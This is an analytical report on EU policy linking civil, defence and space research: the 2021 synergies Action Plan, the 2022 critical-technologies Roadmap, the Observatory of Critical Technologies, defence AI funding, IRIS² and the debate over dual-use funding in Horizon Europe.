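# The EU's plans to link civil and defence technology: the 2021 Action Plan, the 2022 Roadmap and the European Defence Agency

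## The separation of civil and defence research and the 2021 Action Plan

The European Union funds civil and defence research through separate programmes. In its 2021–2027 budget, Horizon Europe funds civil projects, and the European Defence Fund (EDF), with about €8 billion, funds cross-border military research and development. In February 2021 the European Commission published an Action Plan to connect these programmes with each other and with the EU's spending on space. A year later it published a Roadmap on critical technologies for security and defence, which extended the effort to the member states' own programmes. Both documents include artificial intelligence (AI) among the technologies that matter to both civil and military users.

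Such technologies are commonly called dual-use. The European Commission's *Action Plan on synergies between civil, defence and space industries* (2021) uses the term for goods, software and technology with both civilian and defence applications, in line with EU export control law. The term applies regardless of who funded the work, so a purely civil research grant may well produce a dual-use result.

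Results can cross between the sectors in either direction. A spin-off is a defence or space result that the civil economy takes up. The Commission's opening example is the three-point seat belt, which the Swedish engineer Nils Bohlin designed for a car company after working on ejector seats for fighter jets. A spin-in is a civil result used in a defence project. *EU Civil-Defence Synergies* (Fiott and Ketselidis, 2022) describes a gradual shift from spin-offs to spin-ins since the 1960s, as weapons came to contain more electronics and computing from civil research.

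How easily a research result can move between civil and defence use depends partly on its maturity. Research funders express maturity as a technology readiness level (TRL), from 1 for basic research to 9 for a finished product. At the low end, a new method for recognising objects in images has no particular user yet. Near the top, engineers have built the method into a product for one kind of customer, and the versions for a factory and an air force may share little beyond the method itself.

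The Commission manages EU-level funding, including the EDF. The European Defence Agency (EDA) serves the member states' defence ministries, which use it to cooperate on capabilities, research and armaments. The ministries decide what equipment they need, and they buy it. The Commission can therefore change what its own programmes pay for, but it cannot provide a military buyer for the results.

The Commission had tried something similar in 1996, when it proposed closer links between EU research and the programmes of the Western European Armaments Group, an intergovernmental body. It also wanted the EU's next research programme to take dual use into account. Many of these proposals produced no results, according to Fiott and Ketselidis (the latter a senior expert at the Commission). One large difference by 2021 was that the EU had the EDF, its first full programme for cooperative defence projects.

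### Origin, aims and limits

The Action Plan goes back to 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, asked Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, in the letters setting out their tasks as commissioners, to ensure "cross-fertilisation between civil, defence and space industries". The Commission announced a plan for this in its industrial strategy of March 2020. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, welcomed the idea in June 2020 but said the Commission had to respect the different natures and legal bases of the programmes, including the civilian nature of the space programmes.

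The Commission then set three aims. It wanted EU programmes to complement one another, so that the EU would not fund similar work twice (synergies). It wanted defence and space research to bring economic and technological benefits to citizens (spin-offs), although according to a footnote these would come in the medium to long term, when armed forces no longer need to protect the technology for its military advantage. It also wanted European defence projects to use the results of civil industry (spin-ins).

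The Action Plan's scope is narrower than its aims, because it applies only to EU programmes and instruments. It does not cover initiatives that the member states run themselves, such as Permanent Structured Cooperation, a framework for joint defence projects, and the Commission promised only to take the EDA's activities into account. The Commission was trying to link EU programmes without changing their legal bases, which kept civil and defence research separate. A footnote states, for example, that Horizon Europe activities have "an exclusive focus on civil applications".

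### The 11 actions and the sequence behind them

Three of the 11 actions concerned planning and coordination. Under Action 1, the Commission would encourage police, customs and other security authorities to adopt the "capability-driven approach" of the defence and space sectors, in which users first define the capability they need and then state their intention to buy products that provide it. Action 2 was to coordinate EU programmes and ease access to finance. Action 5 was a plan for hybrid standards, which are technical standards that apply to both civil and defence work.

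Another three actions are for companies and research organisations that do not usually work for the military. The Commission offered start-ups and small firms information, training and business support (Action 3). It promised an "innovation incubator" for dual-use technology and cross-border networks to test whether civil technologies are relevant to defence (Action 6). It also promised new ways of funding disruptive technologies, such as open calls or prizes (Action 8), building on EDF rules that allow up to 8% of the fund's budget to be spent on these technologies.

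Action 7 was to create a Cybersecurity Competence Centre with links to the EDF and the space programme. Actions 9 to 11 were flagship projects on drones, secure satellite communications and space traffic management.

Action 4 set out the method meant to coordinate these measures. A new Observatory of Critical Technologies within the Commission would write a classified report every two years on critical technologies, their supply chains and the EU's dependence on others for them. The Commission would use these reports to draw up technology roadmaps, each with a time horizon, milestones and a concrete final aim, and identify the EU programmes that could pay for the work. It could also launch a flagship project if a technology roadmap justified one.

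The Commission launched the first three flagships in the Action Plan itself, before the Observatory existed, based on a "preliminary analysis". Fiott and Ketselidis acknowledge this departure from the sequence and explain that the Commission picked areas that were politically important and technologically mature. They add that the same subjects had already appeared in the conclusions of a 2013 summit of EU leaders. This was a defensible way to start, but it means that the flagships cannot show whether the sequence works.

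### The technology list and AI

As a starting point for the Observatory, the Commission published a table of 22 example technologies in six sectors. Each had to be relevant across the defence, space and related civil industries and help reduce Europe's dependence on others. The first entry is "Artificial Intelligence, advanced analytics and big data". The table also includes quantum technologies, semiconductors, robotics, biotechnologies and autonomous systems. The Commission did not rank the entries, and some are very broad. A single entry on energy, for example, covers storage, renewables, hydrogen and nuclear power. The table shows where civil and military interests overlap, but it is little help in deciding what to fund first.

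The Action Plan covers AI under disruptive technologies rather than in a separate action, and sets ethical conditions in a footnote. Developers must work openly, ensure that applications are safe and socially and environmentally sound, and consider ethics from the outset. They must also assess risks and limit the potential for malicious use and for unintended discrimination by gender, race or disability. The Commission added that EU funding "will guarantee a human-centric and inclusive approach". It referred to its 2020 White Paper on AI and a follow-up proposal due in 2021 for the details.

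These are statements of principle. The Commission named no test for a military AI project to pass and no body to apply one, and it did not distinguish between AI for civil use and AI for weapons. The next footnote, on the EDF, is firmer because it bars the fund from supporting products or technologies that international law prohibits.

### Reactions in 2021

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that represents employers, workers and other civil society groups, endorsed the Action Plan on 8 July 2021 by 195 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Most of the criticism in its *EU action plan on the defence and space industries* (2021) is about how the plan would be carried out. The Committee wanted "synergies by design", with joint planning across programmes, whereas the Commission had mostly looked for overlaps between existing ones. It asked for performance indicators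 in the two-yearly progress reports and for reviews that could stop an action if it produced no value. It also warned that the technology roadmaps might become "pure paper exercises".

The Committee expected technological synergies between the sectors mainly at lower TRLs and in components and subsystems. In AI, many of the underlying models and theories are the same for every sector, so joint early research would save money. But 5G for defence would still differ from commercial 5G because the customers have different requirements, and specialised companies would have to adapt it.

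EuroDefense, a European network on defence questions, and EDTA, a grouping of defence technology associations, had gone further two days earlier. Their joint comment, *Action plan of the European Commission on synergies*, starts from the economics of small firms. A civil company usually has to earn money from a new technology within two to five years, but research and products in defence and space take five to 15 years. Civil firms respond to international markets, while defence firms depend on national governments for funding. The two groups thought the Commission had started from the position of a government funder and expected civil companies to adapt to the defence market. They wanted the defence market to become more like the civil one instead.

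If they are right, several of the actions address the wrong obstacle. The Commission assumed that start-ups and small firms needed to know more about opportunities in defence. According to Eurodefense, they already do, but cannot take on the risk, the long procurement and the cumbersome applications, which succeed less than 20% of the time. To attract private money, companies would also need a binding agreement rather than the "intention" to buy in the capability-driven approach. The comment cites the organisations' own research but does not give the data, so the figures are best read as the experience of people in the trade. The Commission later found some of the same problems.

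### What "completed" meant in November 2022

The European Commission's *First progress report on the implementation of the Action Plan* (2022) describes work by more than 30 Commission departments and agencies, along with the EDA and the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission counted six actions as complete by the end of 2022.

| Action | Deadline set in 2021 | Status in November 2022 | Product |
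|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability planning in civil security | End of 2021 | Complete | Internal report |
| 2. Coordination of EU programmes | End of 2021 | Complete | Internal report |
| 3. Start-ups, small firms, research organisations | Start in second half of 2021 | Ongoing | Conferences, training, national contact points for the EDF |
| 4. Observatory and technology roadmaps | None | Ongoing | No report or technology roadmap yet |
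| 5. Hybrid standards | End of 2022 | Ongoing | Plan still in preparation |
| 6. Incubator and innovation networks | First half of 2022 | Part of EUDIS | Launch of EUDIS, May 2022 |
| 7. Cybersecurity Competence Centre | Start in June 2021 | Complete | Regulation, governing board, network of national centres |
| 8. Funding for disruptive technologies | Start in first half of 2022 | Part of EUDIS | Launch of EUDIS, May 2022 |
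| 9. Drones | None | Complete | Policy paper due that month |
| 10. Secure satellite communications | None | Complete | Legislative proposal, February 2022 |
| 11. Space traffic management | None | Complete | Policy paper, February 2022 |

Calling the flagship projects "complete" is fair on the Commission's own terms, because in 2021 it had promised only to study the three projects and decide on next steps, with legislation where appropriate. The drone project became part of a wider drone strategy, which the Commission adopted in November 2022. The strategy was to cover critical components, research priorities, standards and defences against drones. The paper on space traffic management contains ten measures for avoiding collisions between satellites and debris and for developing a common EU approach. Both are policy documents, and neither delivered hardware.

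The cybersecurity centre legally existed and had a board, but the Commission was still acting on its behalf and did not expect it to become financially autonomous until the second half of 2023.

Actions 1 and 2 delivered less than their wording suggests. For Action 1, the Commission had promised a proposal but produced an internal report. Its findings were partly negative, concluding that defence, aerospace and civil security differ too much for a single planning approach to be feasible. The internal report on Action 2 was more encouraging about the law, as most EU programmes already contained provisions for combining funds. For instance, one project may receive grants from two programmes if they do not cover the same costs, and a good proposal rejected for lack of budget can carry a "seal of excellence" to another funder. The Commission nevertheless found "unintended constraints" and listed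 seven remedies. By November 2022 it had taken up one of them in its policy papers, the idea of amending the framework for dual-use research.

The Commission's most important finding, from Action 6, was that EU programmes can support technology with dual-use potential at low TRLs, but at medium and high TRLs the law obliges each programme to concentrate on either the civil or the defence domain. The incubator therefore could not develop a promising civil technology into a military product within one programme. At best it could pass information about proposals and results between Horizon Europe and the EDF. The Commission folded the incubator and the funding for disruptive technologies into the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), a set of support measures for defence start-ups and small firms. Its analysis for Action 8 also supported part of the EuroDefense complaint, since small companies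 tend to receive small grants and the paperwork can be enough to deter them.

The Commission had some spin-ins to report. In DRONEDGE, a project under the EDF or its precursor programme, the partners were applying an existing simulator of drone swarms to real fixed-wing drones. *Action Plan on synergies between civil, defence and space industries*, a presentation by DG DEFIS, the Commission department for defence industry and space, identifies the simulator as civilian. In another project, 5G COMPAD, engineers were designing a communication system for military platforms based on 5G, the civil mobile standard. Both are the kind of transfer that the Commission had in mind. But the projects were still under way, and the Commission did not show that they were selected because of the Action Plan. The precursor programme was older than the Action Plan, and defence companies had been using civil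 electronics for decades. The Commission also did not supply the performance indicators that the EESC had asked for, so the report has no figure for how much technology crossed from one sector to the other.

### The satellite flagship after 2022

Secure satellite communications has come closest of the three flagships to producing hardware. The Commission proposed a constellation of satellites in several orbits, with quantum encryption, for governments and commercial users. In 2021 the EESC considered the project highly important but could not see how it would create synergies with defence. It suggested adding equipment to the satellites, such as sensors for watching other objects in space.

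The system is now called IRIS². In December 2024 the Commission signed a 12-year concession contract with SpaceRISE, a consortium of the satellite operators SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat. Talks on design, schedule and price lasted for the first seven months of 2026 and ended in an implementation agreement on 7 August. According to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026), the agreement adds 66 satellites in low Earth orbit for defence, security and emergency services, which brings the constellation to 348 and raises secure government capacity within the EU by 60%. Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites* puts the cost at €15.6 billion. Poland has committed €656 million of national money and Hungary €500 million. At the end of November the company ECTRO opened a satellite factory in Charleroi, which the European Commission's *Europe’s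 largest satellite factory for the production of IRIS² satellites* (2026) presents as a step towards manufacturing the network in Europe. The first launches are due by 2029.

The link with defence that the EESC missed in 2021 is now clear enough, but it took the form of additional capacity, which ESA attributes to a changing security environment. IRIS² shows that civil and military users can share EU infrastructure. It is weaker evidence for the Action Plan's other idea, that results from civil research programmes would be used in defence projects.

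### The missing second report

In the Action Plan, the Commission committed to reporting on all 11 actions every two years. The first report appeared in November 2022, so the second was due around the end of 2024. The Commission's *Action Plan* web page listed only the first report in May 2024, before the second was due, and no second report appears to be public as of December 2026. The Commission may have written one for internal use, or it may have stopped reporting as newer defence initiatives took over. The last public account of the whole Action Plan dates from November 2022, when the Observatory had yet to deliver its first report and the plan for hybrid standards was unfinished.

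## The 2022 Roadmap, the Observatory of Critical Technologies and AI

The Roadmap began with a request from the EU's heads of state and government. On 26 February 2021, four days after the Commission published the Action Plan, the European Council (2021), where these leaders meet, called for synergies between civil, defence and space industries, including in AI. It asked the Commission to present by October a plan to boost research on critical technologies and reduce "strategic dependencies", meaning the EU's reliance on foreign suppliers that it cannot easily replace.

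The European Commission's *Roadmap on critical technologies for security and defence* (2022) came out on 15 February 2022, four months late. By then, the Commission also wanted it to shape the research and innovation part of the Strategic Compass, a common strategy for security and defence over the next decade. The member states adopted the Compass on 21 March, less than a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

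### Bringing in the member states

The Action Plan covered only EU programmes, but the member states fund most security and defence research. In the Roadmap, the Commission invited them to commit to a coordinated EU-wide approach. National officials and the Commission would use the Observatory's classified reports and the technology roadmaps to agree on the most urgent areas, then direct both EU and national programmes towards them.

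Fiott and Ketselidis divide the proposals into two tracks. The Commission and the member states share the first, which consists of the technology roadmaps, the coordination of EU and national funding, and a defence innovation scheme. The second is for the Commission alone and includes considering defence when planning civil research (and vice versa) and reviewing the EU's support for dual-use research.

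The joint track was bound to be harder, since the Commission cannot make a government change its research programme. It had also not decided how the coordination would work, and suggested that the Observatory's expert group might handle it. In 2023 the European Parliament asked the Commission to encourage member states to review their defence programmes with critical technologies in mind. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Critical technologies* (2023) lists the expert groups it had set up with member states and industry, and its work with the EDA, but gives no example of a national programme that had changed as a result.

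### More research and fewer foreign suppliers

The first of the Roadmap's two lines of action is more research on critical technologies, proposed when member states spent only 1.2% of their defence budgets on innovation. Much of the money for this was already in the EU budget, including up to €100 million a year from the EDF for disruptive technologies and €1.6 billion from Horizon Europe for civil security research. The Commission added the plan for EUDIS and promised to review the funding of dual-use research in 2023.

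The second line of action uses policy tools other than research funding to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. One is investment screening, which lets governments check foreign takeovers for security risks. Small defence companies often struggle to raise money, so they may turn to foreign investors or become targets for them. At the time, 18 member states had a screening mechanism and six more were preparing one. The Commission urged the rest to follow.

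Almost 80% of the standards used in defence come from civil sectors, so the Commission wanted to explore adding defence requirements when it supports new standards. It was also considering defence work in two industrial alliances, one for processors and semiconductors and the other for cloud computing and industrial data. These alliances bring together companies, public bodies and other groups around a supply chain. In trade policy, the Commission had proposed a regulation against foreign subsidies that distort the EU market. It also pointed out that other countries depend on the EU for some goods, which may help to keep supply chains stable.

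Most of these tools already existed or were in preparation for civil reasons. The Roadmap added a promise to assess security and defence considerations, "as appropriate", whenever the Commission designs or reviews such a tool. The promise is useful but hard to verify, and most of the specific commitments are to explore or encourage something.

The European Economic and Social Committee's *Roadmap on security and defence technologies* (2022), adopted by 165 votes to one with three abstentions, supports the aims but warns that member states may buy from elsewhere even after the EU has helped pay for a technology. European start-ups could then have too few orders to survive. Investment screening can keep these companies in European ownership, but it does not bring them orders. The Committee was particularly worried that governments would respond to the war in Ukraine with quick purchases from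 outside the EU that stifle European development projects.

### The case studies on AI and semiconductors

While setting up the Observatory, the Commission carried out two preliminary case studies, on autonomous systems and semiconductors. It chose these topics because both matter for many kinds of military capability. The published results take up one paragraph each.

The study on autonomous systems looked specifically at AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). The European Commission found the EU behind in skills, data, hardware and testing. Developing a drone that recognises vehicles, for example, requires engineers who can build the software, aerial images to train it on, chips small and efficient enough to run it on board, and somewhere to test whether it still works in fog or under jamming.

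The Commission proposed three kinds of remedy, building on the EU's 2018 AI strategy and the member states' own strategies:

- Research and innovation, for example making more data and AI training available and creating a link to the European Processor Initiative, an EU-funded project to design processors in Europe.
- Infrastructure, such as cloud computing capacity for defence and testing facilities within the EU.
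- Protection of critical assets that the EU already has, for example by screening foreign investment.

The first two remedies respond fairly directly to the four gaps. Investment screening closes none of them, although it may stop them from widening. The Commission did not publish how far behind the EU was in each area, and it attached no budget or deadline to the remedies. AI models themselves are not among the four areas, possibly because the Roadmap appeared nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

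The semiconductor study found that chips are used throughout defence equipment and that the EU lacks factories, known as foundries, to make the most advanced types. The Commission had already proposed a remedy, the European Chips Act, a week earlier, but there was no comparable proposal to accompany the AI study.

Together, the studies suggested that defence has broadly the same weaknesses as other sensitive industries, including shortages of skills and raw materials, and exposure to foreign laws that restrict access to technology. The Commission thought these weaknesses were generally worse in defence, which needs more secure supplies but is a small customer. A chip manufacturer that sells mainly to phone and computer companies has little reason to adapt its products for a few hundred armoured vehicles.

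### Defence AI since 2022

The EDF has since funded AI for several military purposes. *From AI to Quantum* (2025), the European Commission's introduction to a series of factsheets on defence technologies, lists information superiority, operational effectiveness, interoperability, situational awareness and equipment design. The Commission expects to spend more than 10% of the EDF's budget on information superiority, but that category is not the same as AI. The Commission gives totals for biotechnology (€191 million) and for drones and counter-drone systems (close to €1 billion, including the precursor programme), but none for AI, partly because AI is often one component of a larger project and so is hard to count separately.

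Newer funding rounds follow the same pattern. The results of the 2025 call, published in April 2026, cover 57 projects worth about €1.07 billion. CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, lists AI among the fields they will contribute to. The Commission has set aside another €1 billion for 2026. According to its publication *The European Defence Fund in detail*, the topics include a semi-autonomous vessel and a "multi-domain operations cloud". The cloud project is similar to one of the remedies proposed in 2022, computing capacity for defence.

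The largest change concerns computing power. In December 2025 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) amended several EU funding programmes. It makes deploying and operating AI factories and AI gigafactories an objective of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. Gigafactories are computing centres for developing, training and running the largest AI models. The regulation also allows the Connecting Europe Facility, the EU's infrastructure fund, to support them. Separately, it adds defence technologies to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, which steers money from 11 EU programmes towards critical technologies.

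It is less certain how far the gigafactories will serve defence. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe them as key infrastructure for expanding AI in defence technologies, but the articles that create the new funding possibilities do not mention defence. The Connecting Europe Facility prioritises projects by how much they improve critical transport, energy and digital infrastructure, which is mainly a civil test. The Digital Europe Programme gained a general objective of supporting dual-use projects, and for security reasons its managers may exclude foreign-controlled companies from some funding calls and from the computing capacity built under them. But the regulation reserves no computing time for armed forces or defence companies.

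Gigafactories address part of the hardware gap from 2022. They do not by themselves provide military training data or places to test autonomous vehicles, and they will still need advanced chips. The Commission has apparently not published a follow-up that measures progress in the four areas.

### How the Observatory selects technologies

DG DEFIS and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the Observatory together. They gather information from member states, companies and research organisations, with input from the EDA. For now they concentrate on space and defence, but the Commission intends to include civil technologies later.

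The European Commission's *The EU Observatory of Critical Technologies* defines a critical technology by five criteria:

1. The EU has a strategic dependency, with no source of its own and no unrestricted access to a foreign one.
2. The technology is essential for space, security, defence or public order, or for the green and digital transitions within space and defence.
3. It has multiple uses or applications.
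4. Its level of integration is low to medium. This covers components, equipment and subsystems, and the materials, methods and tools needed to make them.
5. It has a clearly identified function and performance.

It appears that a technology must meet all five criteria. The following example, which is the author's own and not a Commission assessment, applies them to an advanced chip for running AI models and then to "AI" as a whole.

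| Criterion | Advanced AI chip | "AI" as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic dependency | Probably met: the EU lacks the most advanced foundries, and foreign governments can restrict exports | No single answer: the EU has its own researchers and developers but relies on foreign hardware |
| 2. Essential | Met, for example for processing images on a drone | Met for many uses |
| 3. Multiple uses | Met: data centres, cars, weapons | Met |
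| 4. Low to medium integration | Met: it is a component | Not met: AI ranges from single algorithms to complete systems |
| 5. Clear function and performance | Met: speed, memory and power use are measurable | Not met: no one function or measure covers it |

The chip probably qualifies, but AI as a whole does not. Some AI software could also qualify, such as a module that identifies ships in radar images, if the EU had no secure source for it. By contrast, the 2021 table of example technologies listed AI in its first entry, together with advanced analytics and big data. The narrower definition is more useful for policy because officials can look for a second supplier of a chip but not of "AI".

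The definition also has a drawback. Of the four gaps in the 2022 case study, only hardware fits it easily. A shortage of engineers or a lack of military data is not a technology. If the Commission relied on the Observatory alone to decide what defence AI needs, it could produce a good list of components but miss the people and data required to use them.

### Delays

The Commission moved the date of the first classified report twice.

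| Announced | First classified report | First technology roadmaps |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | By end of 2022 | No date |
| November 2022 | February 2023 | Third quarter of 2023 |
| Mid-2023 | Second half of 2023 | No date |
| Actual delivery | Early 2024 | From 2025 |

The European Commission's *First progress report on the implementation of the Action Plan on synergies* (2022) explains the Observatory's early problems. The methods were new and untested, staff needed security clearances, and the Commission needed IT systems that could store classified information. It also had to win the trust of companies and governments before they would share anything. The expert group with member states first met in October 2022, so a month later the Observatory still had no data from member states.

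These are believable reasons for a new service that handles secrets, although the Commission could have foreseen most of them when it set the first deadline. The first report was to cover autonomous systems and semiconductors, the same two subjects as the case studies. The Commission had therefore worked on them for about two years by the time member states received the report.

The European Economic and Social Committee had already questioned the plan to report only every two years, given how quickly technology changes. The concern is hard to dismiss in AI, where large language models went from a research product to an everyday tool for companies and ministries between the original deadline for the first report and its delivery.

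The Observatory's output has increased since then. The Commission planned to assess 12 space and defence technologies by 2025, and in that year it began issuing technology roadmaps, which only EU organisations with a need to know can obtain. Their clearest effect so far is in space. The Commission says that those completed in 2025 will feed directly into the part of the EU's 2026–2027 space research programme that covers critical electronic components and equipment. *Critical space Technologies, space EEE components and equipment for EU non-dependence* (2025), a Commission guidance document for Horizon Europe, also draws on the Observatory's findings. The Commission has not named an EDF programme that uses them in the same way.

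### Parliament's resolution of May 2023

On 9 May 2023, while the first report was still overdue, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on critical technologies drafted by the Estonian conservative Riho Terras. The vote was 520 to 76, with 31 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Critical technologies for security and defence* shows that support extended from the Greens to the European Conservatives and Reformists, and that no one in the centre-right or liberal groups voted against. Most of the opposition came from The Left and the far-right Identity and Democracy group.

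The members welcomed the Roadmap and the Observatory. The European Parliament's *Critical technologies for security and defence* (2023), a summary of the committee's draft, lists what they wanted from the Commission:

- It should use the Observatory's findings in full in its classified report and keep Parliament informed of the main results.
- Together with the EDA, it should help member states pool resources, close technology gaps and avoid duplicate projects.
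- It should consider, with the member states, a European mechanism for pooling national money for defence and security research.

The committee also regretted that the EDF had received about 40% less than the Commission originally proposed.

The resolution was not binding. In its reply, the European Commission pointed to the EDF as a way to encourage member states to pool their research money and did not propose a new mechanism. Parliament had asked for more money for critical technologies. The Commission promised the member states the Observatory's classified report, which was meant to guide that spending, but made no specific offer to inform Parliament.

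### The argument over secrecy

In January 2025, Paweł Świeboda, rapporteur for a group that advises the Commission on the economic and social effects of research, called the EU's approach to tracking critical technologies "excessively secretive" in Science Business' *The EU needs ‘radically’ better technology intelligence, its advisers warn* (2025). He also criticised the separate risk assessments of AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnologies, which the Commission and member states carry out while sharing little information, even within governments. In his view, each Commission department studies its own field and nobody has a sufficient overview.

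Świeboda would like something similar to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker, a public tool that compares countries in 64 fields by counting highly cited research papers. He would add patents and market shares to show who uses the technology as well as who studies it.

The Commission told Science Business that the Observatory's reports would remain confidential. The main reason, according to its progress report, is that information about weak points in supply chains is sensitive and companies and governments do not share it easily. The European Economic and Social Committee agreed, because a map of critical dependencies also shows where the EU is vulnerable. A hostile government could use it to decide which exports to cut off. Member states also compete with one another economically, and companies fear that their rivals will obtain what they disclose.

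The Commission has the better case on the detailed reports. A public tracker would not replace them, because a country can publish excellent research on chips and still buy all its chips abroad. But Świeboda's proposal relies largely on data that is already public, so it would not expose any company's suppliers. *De-risky business* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that the EU has made progress in identifying vulnerabilities in supply chains and critical technologies. This finding covers the EU's economic security work as a whole, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Observatory contributed.

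The Commission has a reason to withhold parts of its list, because under the first criterion, even naming a technology as critical reveals that the EU has no secure source for it. Yet in 2022 it published short findings on autonomous systems and semiconductors, including the areas where the EU was behind. As a compromise, it could publish similar findings from later assessments without naming suppliers or weapons.

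## Defence uses of research funded by Horizon Europe

Article 7(1) of the 2021 regulation that set up Horizon Europe requires research and innovation in the programme to focus exclusively on civil applications. The Action Plan and the Roadmap could not remove this legal obstacle, so both worked around it. The Commission's 2018 proposal had given Horizon Europe a civil focus but not an exclusive one, while the EDF was to focus exclusively on defence. Parliament and the Council made Horizon Europe's focus exclusive too during the negotiations. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024), this was an explicit political choice to treat civil and defence research as separate fields, with different participants, rules and markets.

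### What the rule allowed

Eligibility for Horizon Europe funding depended on the aim of the proposal. A project could produce a result with military uses, but a proposal that included a military application could not receive funding. The European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, which gives grants and equity to individual start-ups under Horizon Europe, had therefore supported companies working on drones, unmanned vehicles, cybersecurity and AI, as long as their projects were civil. In answers to applicants for one call, the European Commission applied the restriction to the activities it paid for during the project and treated later use of the results separately.

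Defence companies could take part if their work in the project was purely civil. If the work had a defence application, defence ministries could not use Horizon Europe's money for innovation procurement, in which a public body pays to develop something it may later buy. This restriction mattered because the Commission names the lack of first customers, especially public ones, among the reasons dual-use results often fail commercially.

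Spin-offs, which put defence results to civil use, were easier than the reverse because a Horizon Europe project could not add a military aim. Since 2023, the EIC's Transition scheme, which helps researchers turn results into products, has accepted proposals based on EDF results, provided that the new project is exclusively civil.

### Whether technology is neutral at low TRLs

In the Roadmap, the Commission treated technology as "neutral" at TRL 1–4 and said that its dual-use character appears at TRL 5–6. There is some logic to this, because at TRL 5–6 engineers test a technology in conditions similar to those of its eventual use, so they have to decide what those conditions are. A system for finding diseased trees needs trials in orchards, while one for finding tanks needs trials with smoke and camouflage.

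But the claim oversimplifies both early research and finished products. The European Commission wrote more cautiously in 2024 that the uses of fundamental research are "not always known" at the start, which implies that they sometimes are. A team looking for a new way to detect quiet submarines probably knows at TRL 2 that navies would be the main users. A finished civil product, meanwhile, may need little or no adaptation for military use. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where civilian drones and satellite communications quickly became military assets.

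Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are more useful for predicting when the civil-only rule will cause problems. The Commission found in 2022 that these problems arise at medium and high TRLs. By then, a company has to tell funders who will buy its product. The EIC Accelerator, which supports companies at this stage, was the first part of Horizon Europe that the EU opened to projects with defence uses.

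### The three options of 2024

The White Paper, published on 24 January 2024, was the review of dual-use funding that the Roadmap had promised for 2023. The Commission asked the public to comment on three options by 30 April:

1. Improve the present system without changing the law. The Commission could search its project databases for results with uses in the other sector, label dual-use projects and coordinate the work programmes of Horizon Europe and the EDF more closely.
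2. Replace "exclusive focus" with "focus" in selected parts of the next research programme, which starts in 2028. The EU would no longer have to reject excellent proposals there because they also had a military aim, although some civil researchers might hesitate to take part.
3. Create a separate instrument for dual-use research, with its own budget and rules. It would be more visible, but applicants would face yet another programme, and its budget would be hard to adjust later.

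The second option is close to the Commission's 2018 wording, limited to parts of the programme. The Commission was less keen on the third option. It expected that few products could be designed for both markets from the start, because civil and military customers usually want quite different things.

Science Business reported after the consultation that universities and academic institutions largely rejected opening the next programme to dual-use projects. Their answers represent many of the people who would have to carry out the research, but not everyone who responded, since industry, national authorities and civil society groups also took part.

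### What counts as dual-use

The options depend on the term "dual-use", which the EU had not defined for research funding. The Action Plan used the definition from export control law, which comes with a list of several hundred controlled items. Export controls are meant to stop technology from reaching the wrong users, so their definition is an awkward guide to what the EU should fund. At the time, the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, classed technology as dual-use only if most of its expected revenue came from civil customers. Software that earned 70% of its revenue from armies and 30% from farms would have been dual-use under export control law but not for the bank. The European Commission reported that the lack of a common definition made it difficult to prepare joint investments with the EIB.

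The European Innovation Council has since adopted a third definition. Under its *FAQs* on the 2026 calls, a dual-use innovation needs a credible business case in both civilian and defence markets, and sales to police, border guards or civil protection services count as civilian. This test is workable for start-ups, which have to show investors their likely customers anyway. It would be of little use for a physicist at TRL 2 who has no product and no market, so what counts as dual-use remains an open question for most of what Horizon Europe funds.

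### The case for opening and the objections

Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, said in July 2025 that "the division between civil and defence applications is very often artificial" and that Europe must not miss research that would make its people safer, according to Science Business' *Horizon Europe will be 'dual use by default,' Zaharieva says*. The Council of the EU's *EU research and innovation for dual use, security and defence* (2025), a discussion paper for ministers, states that other global powers already exploit the links between civil and defence research.

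The Commission's economic argument builds on the shift towards spin-ins. Private investment is higher and development faster in the civil sector, so a rule that makes civil researchers leave out military uses cuts armed forces off from much of the best work. This is plausible, but the Commission did not say how many good proposals the rule had excluded. The number would be hard to find, since applicants who knew the rule would not have mentioned military uses.

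A study by the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services for the European Parliament, due to be presented in late November 2026, identifies a different bottleneck. It covers seven groups of technologies, including AI, and finds that Europe often produces knowledge that others commercialise. In quantum technology, Europe has one of the highest concentrations of researchers but holds around 10% of patents, against about 49% for the United States. Co-author Nadine Whelpton told the European Science-Media Hub that the main barrier was a shortage of risk capital for companies ready to grow. The researchers want the EU to prioritise dual-use technologies in its next long-term budget. Their findings support equity investment in growing companies more directly than they support military aims in university research.

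The League of European Research Universities (LERU) objected to the process as well as the substance when the Commission proposed in April 2025 to open the EIC Accelerator before the current programme had ended. It called this "fait accompli approach" unacceptable and pointed out that academics had asked only a year earlier to keep the exclusive civilian focus, which LERU said had lasted more than 40 years (*Alarm over EU plan to use Horizon funding for defence*, Times Higher Education).

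René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament responsible for part of the legislation on the next programme, accuses the Commission of trying to "squeeze as much out of" the EU budget as possible for defence. He told Science Business, in *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*, that the treaties prohibit the EU budget from directly funding member states' defence spending and that dual-use is one way around this. The legal objection is weaker for defence research, which the EU already funds openly through the EDF. The budget objection is harder to answer, because dual-use and civil proposals to the European Innovation Council compete for the same money, even though neither gets preference. Unless the total grows, funding military projects leaves less for civil ones.

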